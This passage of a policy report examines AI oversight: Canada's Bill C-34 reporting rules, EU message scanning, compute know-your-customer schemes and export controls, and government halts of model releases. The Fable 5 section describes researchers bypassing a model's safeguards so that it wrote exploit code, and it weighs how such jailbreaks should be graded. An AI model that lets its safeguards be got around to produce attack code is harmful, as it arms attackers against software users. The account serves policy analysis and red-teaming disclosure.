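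Publishing OpenAI's rule would probably not have led its leaders to contact the police in June 2025, since they already knew the rule. It could have let ministers and the public object to the word "imminent" before anybody died. They raised roughly that objection afterwards. Geist and the province therefore disagree less than they appear to. He accepts that the state may have to set a standard, and they differ mainly on whether it should do so before or after people outside the companies know how the companies' current standards work. Geist would have the state wait until they know, which seems better, because a legislature that set a threshold today would be guessing how many harmless people it was sending the police to visit.

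### What Canada's bill would require

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June, is closer to Geist's position than to British Columbia's. The bill covers social media, chatbots and some other online services, and would create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission. Two of its provisions deal with users who may be about to hurt someone.

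Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a currently available crisis service where they can talk to a human. The section does not require the company to tell the police or have its staff read anything. Software must check every message for such statements, but a chatbot already processes every message to reply, so the extra loss of privacy is small. The measure would do more to help people in distress than to hinder someone who has already decided to act.

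Under section 58, each company must give the commission a digital safety plan that describes "the criteria and processes, if any" by which it decides whether to notify the police. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the police forces that received them and the circumstances of each. The company must publish the plan, leaving out personal information, those circumstances and any other details of notifications that could prejudice a criminal investigation. If Parliament passes the bill as it stands, Canadians should learn what threshold each company uses and how often it notifies the police.

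The words "if any" mean that a company may have no criteria, as long as it says so. The section applies to content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The risk need not be imminent, so the section would cover messages like those in the Tumbler Ridge case, but it would only require the company to explain how it handles them.

Regulations could still create a duty to report. Section 52 requires companies to take whatever measures the regulations set for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. That wording looks broad enough to include notifying the police. If so, officials could introduce the duty without a new vote in Parliament. An opinion article in the Epoch Times on the bill's AI rules argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue will push companies to do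 more than the law requires. The existing text gives little cause for this fear about referrals, because it penalises companies for secrecy but not for failing to notify the police, though regulations under section 52 could change that.

Canada's justice minister must publish a statement on how each government bill affects the rights in the Charter, part of the country's constitution. The statement for this bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), is dated 19 October and lists the protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill may affect. A law that authorises a search must strike an appropriate balance between privacy and the state's interest, and intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. This right restrains the state, so a law that compels a company to report a user is easier to challenge under it than a report the company makes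 voluntarily. A reporting duty under section 52 would therefore raise a much more serious constitutional question than the disclosure rules in section 58.

On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments succeed. Most of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of online hate. The disclosure rules may also take a long time to have any effect. The commission does not exist yet, and an opposition MP quoted in Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) said that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or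 more to start issuing rules and guidance.

### The European dispute over private messages

The European Union has argued since 2022 about a more intrusive kind of scanning. In May of that year, the European Commission proposed letting a court or independent authority order a messaging service to search its users' messages for child sexual abuse material and for adults grooming children. An order would have required evidence of a significant risk that people were using the service for abuse. Such evidence is specific to the service but not to any particular user, so an order could have covered millions of people who had never sent an illegal image.

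Neither of the EU's two legislative bodies accepted this. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to limit the orders to individuals or groups under reasonable suspicion, and to exempt messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its own version and proposed to let companies continue scanning voluntarily, as they had been doing under a temporary 2021 exception to EU privacy law that legislators had extended to April 2026. So by the end of 2025 the dispute had shifted to whether companies may scan everyone voluntarily.

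Chatbot companies already commonly scan conversations by choice. The EU exception concerned services that carry messages between people, whereas a chatbot company's own system is the other party to the conversation. The system has to process each message to answer it, so scanning doesn't open messages that were otherwise closed to the company. Users may still expect that no human will read what they wrote, and a law ordering companies to search conversations for the police would raise much the same objections as the 2022 proposal.

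The case for scanning is also stronger for abuse images than for violent plans. Software can compare a picture with the digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, and it rarely makes a mistake. The picture is illegal, so nobody has to guess what its owner will do next. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matches of this kind. OpenAI, which also publishes its totals, sent 126,597 reports over the same period. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, but not to search for it.

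New images and grooming are harder because the software must interpret the content. Anthropic's classifier for uncatalogued images produced 2,018 reports. A plan to shoot people at a school is harder still, since there is no catalogue of such plans to compare it with and describing one is usually legal. Reviewers must decide from the user's words alone whether the user will act.

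## Identifying computing customers: records for all, refusal for some

Many companies that rent out computing power cannot see what their customers are working on, but they know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. A know-your-customer rule also requires them to verify each customer's name, but not to judge what anyone meant by a message. A name reveals less about a person than his conversations do, so it gives the provider much less evidence for deciding whether he is dangerous.

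### How a scheme for compute works

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. According to Egan and Heim, the compute used for the largest training runs grew 55-million-fold between 2010 and 2023. Most developers found it impractical to build their own data centres, so they rented computing power from a small group of mostly American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A government can keep track of these few suppliers, though not of everyone who writes AI software.

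Egan and Heim's proposal was the first full design for such a scheme. A customer approaching the compute threshold would identify itself and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check this information against government registers and keep records of the compute it supplied or refused. It would watch for warning signs, such as a project that outgrows its stated size, or chips that seem to be training a model when the customer said it would only run one. It would report high-risk customers to the government and refuse anyone the law bars.

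The identity check requires no evidence against the customer and is justified only by the abstract risk that somebody will use a very large training run to build something dangerous. Refusal requires much more. Egan and Heim proposed requiring providers to get a licence before supplying above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations it considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers. A customer that would not explain where its money came from might also lose access.

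Reports to the government are harder to classify, because many of the suggested warning signs are facts about a group the customer belongs to. A company could fit the high-risk profile if its directors are affiliated with a research institute in a "country of concern", or if it asked for significantly more compute than the leading models normally need. The most ambitious developer would always show the second sign, however careful it was.

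### What banks and hotels already do

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking. The US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to make it harder for criminals to hide money. Under the Act and the Treasury's regulations, banks had to record who their customers were, keep copies of many cheques and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress relied on a general finding that such records are highly useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and did not require suspicion of any particular customer.

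The US Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that a bank does not search or seize anything by keeping records, because the government still needs a subpoena or other legal process to get them. He also held that the duty to report large cash transactions did not violate the banks' rights, but left open whether it violated depositors' rights, because none of the depositors who sued had shown that they made such transactions. Justice Powell agreed with the result but warned that much wider reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions, since what people spend can reveal what they do and believe. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that forcing a bank to copy its customers' cheques was already a seizure.

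Congress and the Treasury have since also required banks to identify all their customers, report transactions they have reason to suspect, and block the accounts of people on sanctions lists. More burdensome measures require more evidence, as they do in Egan and Heim's scheme.

It is unclear how much the reports achieve. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Banks pay for this work and would like to do less of it, and the figure may be too low because investigators can also search the government's database without contacting the bank. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 72 per cent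 of personnel at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Most reports probably lead to nothing, but most investigators find the collection useful. Neither survey measured how many crimes the reports prevented.

A case about hotels limits how the police may obtain identity records. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review an officer's demand before they complied. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the register. The Court did not require suspicion of a guest, just as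 it had not required suspicion in the special-needs searches of customs officers. A simple administrative subpoena would be enough, as long as the hotel could contest it before complying.

A KYC law for compute that followed both cases would probably survive in an American court. But the right to contest a demand belongs to the hotel or the cloud provider, which may not want to use it. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in the records their bank keeps about them. It made an exception in 2018 for records of where a person's mobile phone has been, so a detailed log of a cloud customer's activity might get more protection than the customer's name.

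### Counting to 10^26

The best-known American compute threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above that size, and SB 53 uses the same figure. The total is:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run actually achieves. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that utilisation is 40 per cent. The total is:

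20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25

The run stays below the threshold, which it would take about 145 days to reach. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run that long would cost about $140 million, so a KYC rule with this threshold would affect very few customers.

Egan and Heim say a provider can easily work out a customer's total computation from its bills, but the bills don't include utilisation. A provider that assumed its customer was using the chips at full speed would report a run of 10^26 operations after 58 days, when the true total was 4 × 10^25. A rule based on chip-hours, adjusted for chip speed, would be a cruder measure of the model but much harder to dispute.

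A count of training operations also misses several routes to a dangerous model.

If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth of the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore wanted regular reviews of the threshold. But a government that keeps lowering it will catch more harmless customers, because ordinary projects grow at the same time. The 2023 order partly avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which the 20,000 chips in the example would pass in about three and a half hours. This lower threshold had a more specific justification than size alone, because it was tied to one kind of data and one kind of harm.

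A developer can split an order by training for 75 days with one provider, saving the half-finished model and continuing with another. Each provider then sees about 5 × 10^25 operations. Providers could detect this by comparing customer lists, but Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, doesn't need a training run. Running thousands of copies as hacking agents still takes a lot of compute, but a training threshold doesn't count compute used after training, and Egan and Heim left this kind of use out of their proposal.

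The largest developers can also train models in their own data centres, where no provider can check them. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might have to monitor themselves and keep the same records. A company can log its own chip-hours, but verifying its own identity would give it almost no new information.

### American rules since 2023

The US government has tried six times to require reporting, identity checks or licences for large amounts of compute. The attempts differ in what triggers the requirements and in whether the stated danger comes from a country, a customer or a model.

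| Measure | Trigger | Stated danger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | A training run above 10^26 operations | A model | Revoked January 2025 |
| Proposed cloud rule, January 2024 | A foreign customer opens an account | Mainly a customer; for training reports, a model | Not finalised |
| AI Diffusion Rule's warning sign, January 2025 | A provider helps train a controlled model for a company from outside a list of trusted countries | A model reaching the wrong country | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
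| Rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | An exporter asks to sell certain chips to China | A customer | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | A finding that a foreigner's remote use of a chip could pose a serious risk | A use; in debate, mostly a country | Passed by the House only |
| Licensing rule, November 2026 | Knowledge that a data centre will supply much compute to companies from certain countries | A country | In force |

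President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. It had applied to developers, and it refused nobody anything.

The cloud rule proposed in January 2024 would have been the first general KYC duty for computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, traces the rule to a January 2021 order about foreign hackers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) contains the text, which would have required American providers to verify every foreign customer, whatever the size of the purchase, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Someone abroad renting a small server for a website would have had to give a name, an address, a means of payment, an email address and a telephone number. American customers were exempt, but providers can't tell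 who is American without asking, so Americans would have had to identify themselves too.

The proposal required more evidence before the government could act against anyone. The department could order special measures, such as closing or restricting accounts, only if the Commerce Secretary had "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a foreign person or country was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. A provider could also turn away customers whose identity it could not establish. This required no evidence of danger, but the customer could usually reverse the refusal by producing a document.

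The department's proposal added a duty to report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Its definition of a powerful model covered the three main routes to catastrophe (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control), but the technical threshold was left for later. The department never finalised the proposal, and AGORA lists it as not enacted.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exporting advanced chips to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule also controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a cloud provider should treat helping to train such a model as a "red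 flag" if the customer was a company headquartered outside a list of trusted countries. The stated reason was a "substantial risk" that the customer would send the weights somewhere they were not allowed to go. The provider then had to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply for one.

Banks usually look for something odd, such as a series of deposits just below $10,000. A developer in India training a large model for the Indian market would have raised this red flag without doing anything odd. But asking a question is a mild response, and the answer might have given the provider its first specific evidence about the customer.

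In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the department formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### Checks at one remove

In January 2026 the US government became more willing to allow chip sales to China, on condition that customers were checked. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, instead of presuming denial. The exporter must submit the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and a list of intended remote users who are in, or have parent companies in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Military users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List may not have remote access.

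This is a clear example of identifying many customers in order to refuse a few. Its weakness is that it relies on the chip buyer to check its own customers. A data centre operator in China that rents chips to a Chinese military contractor may have little reason to report this, and American officials cannot easily inspect the data centre.

The rule also mixes security with trade. Sales of a given chip to China may not exceed half the amount sold in the United States, and may not delay any American order. These conditions protect American customers' supply and limit China's total computing power, but they do not depend on what a particular buyer would use the chips for. Officials also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so in one respect the rule treats a Chinese buyer more leniently at home than abroad.

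### From buying chips to renting them

For years, American export controls covered selling chips but not renting out time on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

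The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate this directly. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still a bill in June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The bill would apply to a foreigner's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. "Serious" describes how bad the harm would be, but "could" sets almost no minimum for its likelihood. The Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees what risk a regulation addressed, how it would help and what it might cost the economy, but would not need their approval. The debate, printed in the Congressional Record's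 *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), was mostly about China, although one sponsor also mentioned training models that could help make weapons of mass destruction or evade human oversight.

Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the case for the bill as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Egan and Heim had argued in 2023 that renting is safer than selling, because the provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. Their argument holds for the chips but less well for the models trained on them. Once a training run ends, the customer can download the model, and the provider can't recall it, just as an exporter can't recall a chip. Cutting off a customer therefore helps only if someone notices the problem during the run.

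The department acted without waiting for the Senate, and its rule of 19 November 2026 controls renting indirectly, through the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, when there is "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials decide applications case by case.

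The "knowledge" required of the exporter is knowledge of where the data centre's customers have their headquarters. Nobody has to know, or even suspect, that one of them is planning anything. The stated dangers include better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and the rule links none of them to a named customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that parent companies' nationality had already determined who needed a licence to *buy* such chips since November 2023.

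The November rule is thus the main exception to the pattern in which any customer may have to be identified but only listed or suspicious ones may be refused. Its defenders can say that the threat is specific at the level of the state, because China's government is an identified rival whose armed forces want advanced AI, and it can put pressure on any company based there. This argument is serious, and much better than a general fear of foreigners, but it still assigns the same risk to a maker of medical software as to a military contractor. The rule does make one distinction by use. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies on the ground that they do not pose the same threat.

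According to Morrison Foerster, a volume counts as significant at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100's TPP is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The licensing rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch with 10^26 operations.

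Measuring capacity has advantages over counting training operations. The rule applies whether the customer trains a model or runs one, and officials need not estimate utilisation. Data centres that operate as a unified whole count as one, so it is harder to split an order within a single company's network. A customer could still divide its business among unconnected providers. The rule also concerns chips overseas, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could fill that gap.

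The rule also affects customers from other countries, because data centres must investigate every customer's direct and indirect ownership to find out which ones are Chinese. A restriction on one country therefore creates a duty to run KYC checks on many people who have no connection with it.

### Is a name less intrusive than a conversation?

Defenders of compute KYC can point out that the EU's highest court ranked identity records as the least intrusive kind of communications data. The comparison is fair for a scheme like Egan and Heim's, which covers companies that spend tens of millions of dollars and have already given the same documents to their banks. Companies have no innermost feelings to protect, and although their owners lose a little privacy, nobody reads the companies' code.

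The 2024 proposal would have required providers to record much more than names. They would have had to log the internet address from which a foreign customer used or managed an account, with the date and time of each access, and keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Such a log can reveal when a person works and travels, so it is closer to the traffic data that the EU judges protected more strictly. The rule would also have covered dissidents and journalists who rent a server abroad to hide their identity from their own governments. Providers would have had to protect the records from unauthorised access, by encryption or other methods, which would have reduced the risk of a leak but not eliminated it.

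Refusal can do more damage than identification. A start-up that loses its compute because its owner shares a name with someone on a list may not survive until the provider corrects the mistake. Banks often close the accounts of lawful customers whose business looks risky, since a bank gains little from keeping them and could be fined heavily if it misjudges one. Cloud providers would have the same incentive. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to have redress procedures for customers they could not verify, but left the details to them.

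The cost of compliance depends mainly on how many providers and customers a scheme covers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expected a compute scheme to be far cheaper because it would affect only a few customers of a few large providers. But the 2024 proposal covered every American provider, required a written programme and an annual certificate from each, and made them drop a foreign reseller within 30 days if it failed to fix its own checks. If compliance cost every provider $500,000 a year, it would take 5 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $10 million and 0.0005 per cent at one with sales of $100 billion. The proposal let providers fit their programmes to their size and offered exemptions to companies with good systems for detecting abuse, but small companies are the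 least likely to have such systems.

The strongest reason to doubt that KYC would work well is that customers can evade it. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits to stay under the limit, and Congress eventually made that a crime. Others hid behind shell companies. The US Treasury responded with a rule requiring companies to report their true owners from January 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States. A cloud provider checking who owns an American shell company therefore has no complete federal register to consult and must rely largely on what the customer tells it.

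Splitting a large purchase to evade checks is harder with compute than with cash. A courier can carry $9,000 to each of twenty banks, but a developer that spreads a training run over twenty providers has to move an enormous file each time and keep the software working on every system. Large runs are therefore hard to hide, which is a good argument for a high threshold. A hacker who needs fifty chips for a week can find them easily, perhaps from a provider in a country with no KYC rule. For customers of that size, universal checks would require much more record-keeping and probably catch only careless offenders.

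An abstract risk is therefore a good enough reason to identify the few customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. It is a much weaker reason to identify everyone who rents a server, although the plentiful specific evidence of ordinary cybercrime may justify some of those checks. In both cases the records are most useful after something has gone wrong. If investigators trace an attack to a group of rented chips, they know whom to question if the customer's name was verified, whereas an unverified account may lead only to a stolen credit card.

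## Halting a release: test results, suspicion and legal authority

A know-your-customer rule may reveal who trained a model, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe to release. A deployment halt restricts the model directly, which also keeps it from people who would have used it to repair software or design drugs.

### Delay, staged access and withdrawal

A delay before release is usually the mildest kind of halt. The developer loses revenue and users wait longer for an improvement, but nobody depends on the model yet. A modest suspicion can justify a short delay if somebody uses the time to test the model. The danger is that nobody decides in advance which test result would end the delay.

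Staged access gives the model to a small group first, such as software companies that want to find flaws in their own products before attackers do. It requires evidence that general release would be dangerous. It also requires a reason for choosing these recipients, because early access to a powerful model is worth a lot of money and a hospital software company left off the list is no more dangerous than one on it.

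Withdrawing a model after release disrupts people who have already built it into their work, so it should normally require stronger evidence than delaying a release. But attackers may already be using the model, which makes waiting for proof riskier than it was before release. A government could address both concerns by suspending the model for a few days on limited evidence, if it then had to produce more to keep the model suspended. It cannot suspend an open-weight model after release, so any evidence must be available before then.

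### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington", according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The stated reason was the model's capabilities and did not depend on any customer's plans.

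Staged access suits this kind of danger because a software flaw stops being useful to attackers once the software's owner fixes it. Suppose a model can find 10,000 serious flaws, and defenders with exclusive access fix a tenth of the remaining ones each week. About 2,800 are left after 12 weeks (10,000 × 0.9^12), and about 800 after 24. Most of the benefit comes early, and it ends once attackers get a comparable model elsewhere.

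The White House had resisted safety rules for AI, but Mythos Preview led it to change its position. In May, President Trump abandoned a draft order that would have asked companies to give the government access to their best models for 90 days before release. On 2 June he signed a version that asked for up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

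Under a disclaimer in the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Both the administration and its critics have read this too broadly. Agencies can still use the powers they already have under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

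### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had access to much the same ability.

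At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

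The public learned the government's reasons mostly second-hand. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports the official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

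The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards far enough for the model to identify a number of software flaws and write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

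On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

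### Was the trigger specific?

The Amazon report was fairly specific, judged by the five questions about a risk. It concerned a named model, a technique that testers could repeat and a clear mechanism of harm. It included no attacker, date or likelihood, but neither did the evidence in *Pfizer*.

But the report showed very little about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Security researchers distinguish a narrow bypass, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside testers had tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its release without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic suspected that no developer could prevent every narrow bypass. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

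A calculation supports this objection. Suppose a model is so well protected that any one team of testers has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a narrow bypass. If 300 teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If any bypass were enough to halt a model, a halt would therefore depend mainly on how many teams had looked for one. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to keep testers away.

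The government could have made a better argument than the one that reached the public. When testers get past new safeguards within days, the safeguards may be weaker than they appeared in earlier tests, and somebody might turn a narrow bypass into a broad one. The potential harm would then depend on everything the underlying model could do, which was far more than Amazon had demonstrated. This argument might well justify suspending the model for several days while experts studied the report. Officials did not publish their reasons, so it is unknown whether they reasoned this way.

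The reason for the halt matters because it determines what would end it. If officials were worried about the bypass, a specific risk, Anthropic could fix it. If they were worried that government networks were not ready, nothing Anthropic did to Fable 5 would help, and officials would have the same general reason to hold back any model with similar abilities. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had fixed the bypass and a few weeks had passed, so the timing fits either explanation.

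The directive may also have been retaliation. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or dislike of Anthropic had motivated the directive. The quarrel doesn't prove retaliation, but with a written statement of reasons, a court would have had something to check.

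A ban on foreigners also did not match the danger, since an American criminal can use a bypass just as easily. According to Transformer, the department wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export controls because they were available, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that companies should now consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer that had verified every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans. So a halt that required no surveillance at first may lead companies to check the identity of ordinary chatbot users.

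A specific finding that officials keep secret can still protect the public if it is correct. But secrecy makes a mistaken finding hard to correct, because the people who could correct it don't know what it is. Anthropic could respond only because it obtained what it believed was the underlying report. Judges may not see the reasons either, because the 2018 statute behind most Commerce Department export controls exempts those controls from the usual procedure for challenging an agency's decision in court. Officials have good reason not to publish a working bypass, but they could give it to the developer and, in confidence, to a judge.

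Many of the directive's critics wanted the government to have some power to halt releases. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Transformer accepted that a licensing system might be necessary but objected that this decision rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Congress should allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

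A published threshold would need some way to grade a bypass. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and its first version has four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The scale is a sensible start, but the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to judge. If a government adopted it as a legal test, independent experts should set the score that leads to a halt.

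### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American company to restrict a model's launch. If the official quoted on Fable 5 was right, Anthropic had already refused a similar government request.

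OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but on less strict terms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

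Nobody published a finding against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had judged that the model fell short of "critical", the top grade in its own framework, and that it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. The model was evidently restricted because it was new and very capable, which is an abstract risk. Such a risk could easily justify a measure as mild as a 13-day delay. But OpenAI's customers had no way to know which test result would end the wait or why 20 particular companies did not have to wait.

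It is disputed whether anyone made OpenAI do this. According to Fortune (2026), the company described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when reporters wrote in July that the administration had given OpenAI permission, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The Center for American Progress considers the system voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused. This is a reasonable inference from the timing. OpenAI accepted conditions that it publicly said should not become the long-term default, and a company may comply with a request because it expects an order if it refuses.

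The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Officials went over it with selected companies three days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people familiar with those meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used it.

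The framework excludes open models. It explicitly does not restrict them after release, which is realistic because a restriction would achieve little by then. Excluding them from testing before release is much harder to defend. Such testing is more valuable for open models, because a government that finds a problem in a closed model after launch can still have the developer switch it off.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies, which have seen the rules, while smaller developers have to guess (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*), who could not establish which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing those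 models with foreign governments.

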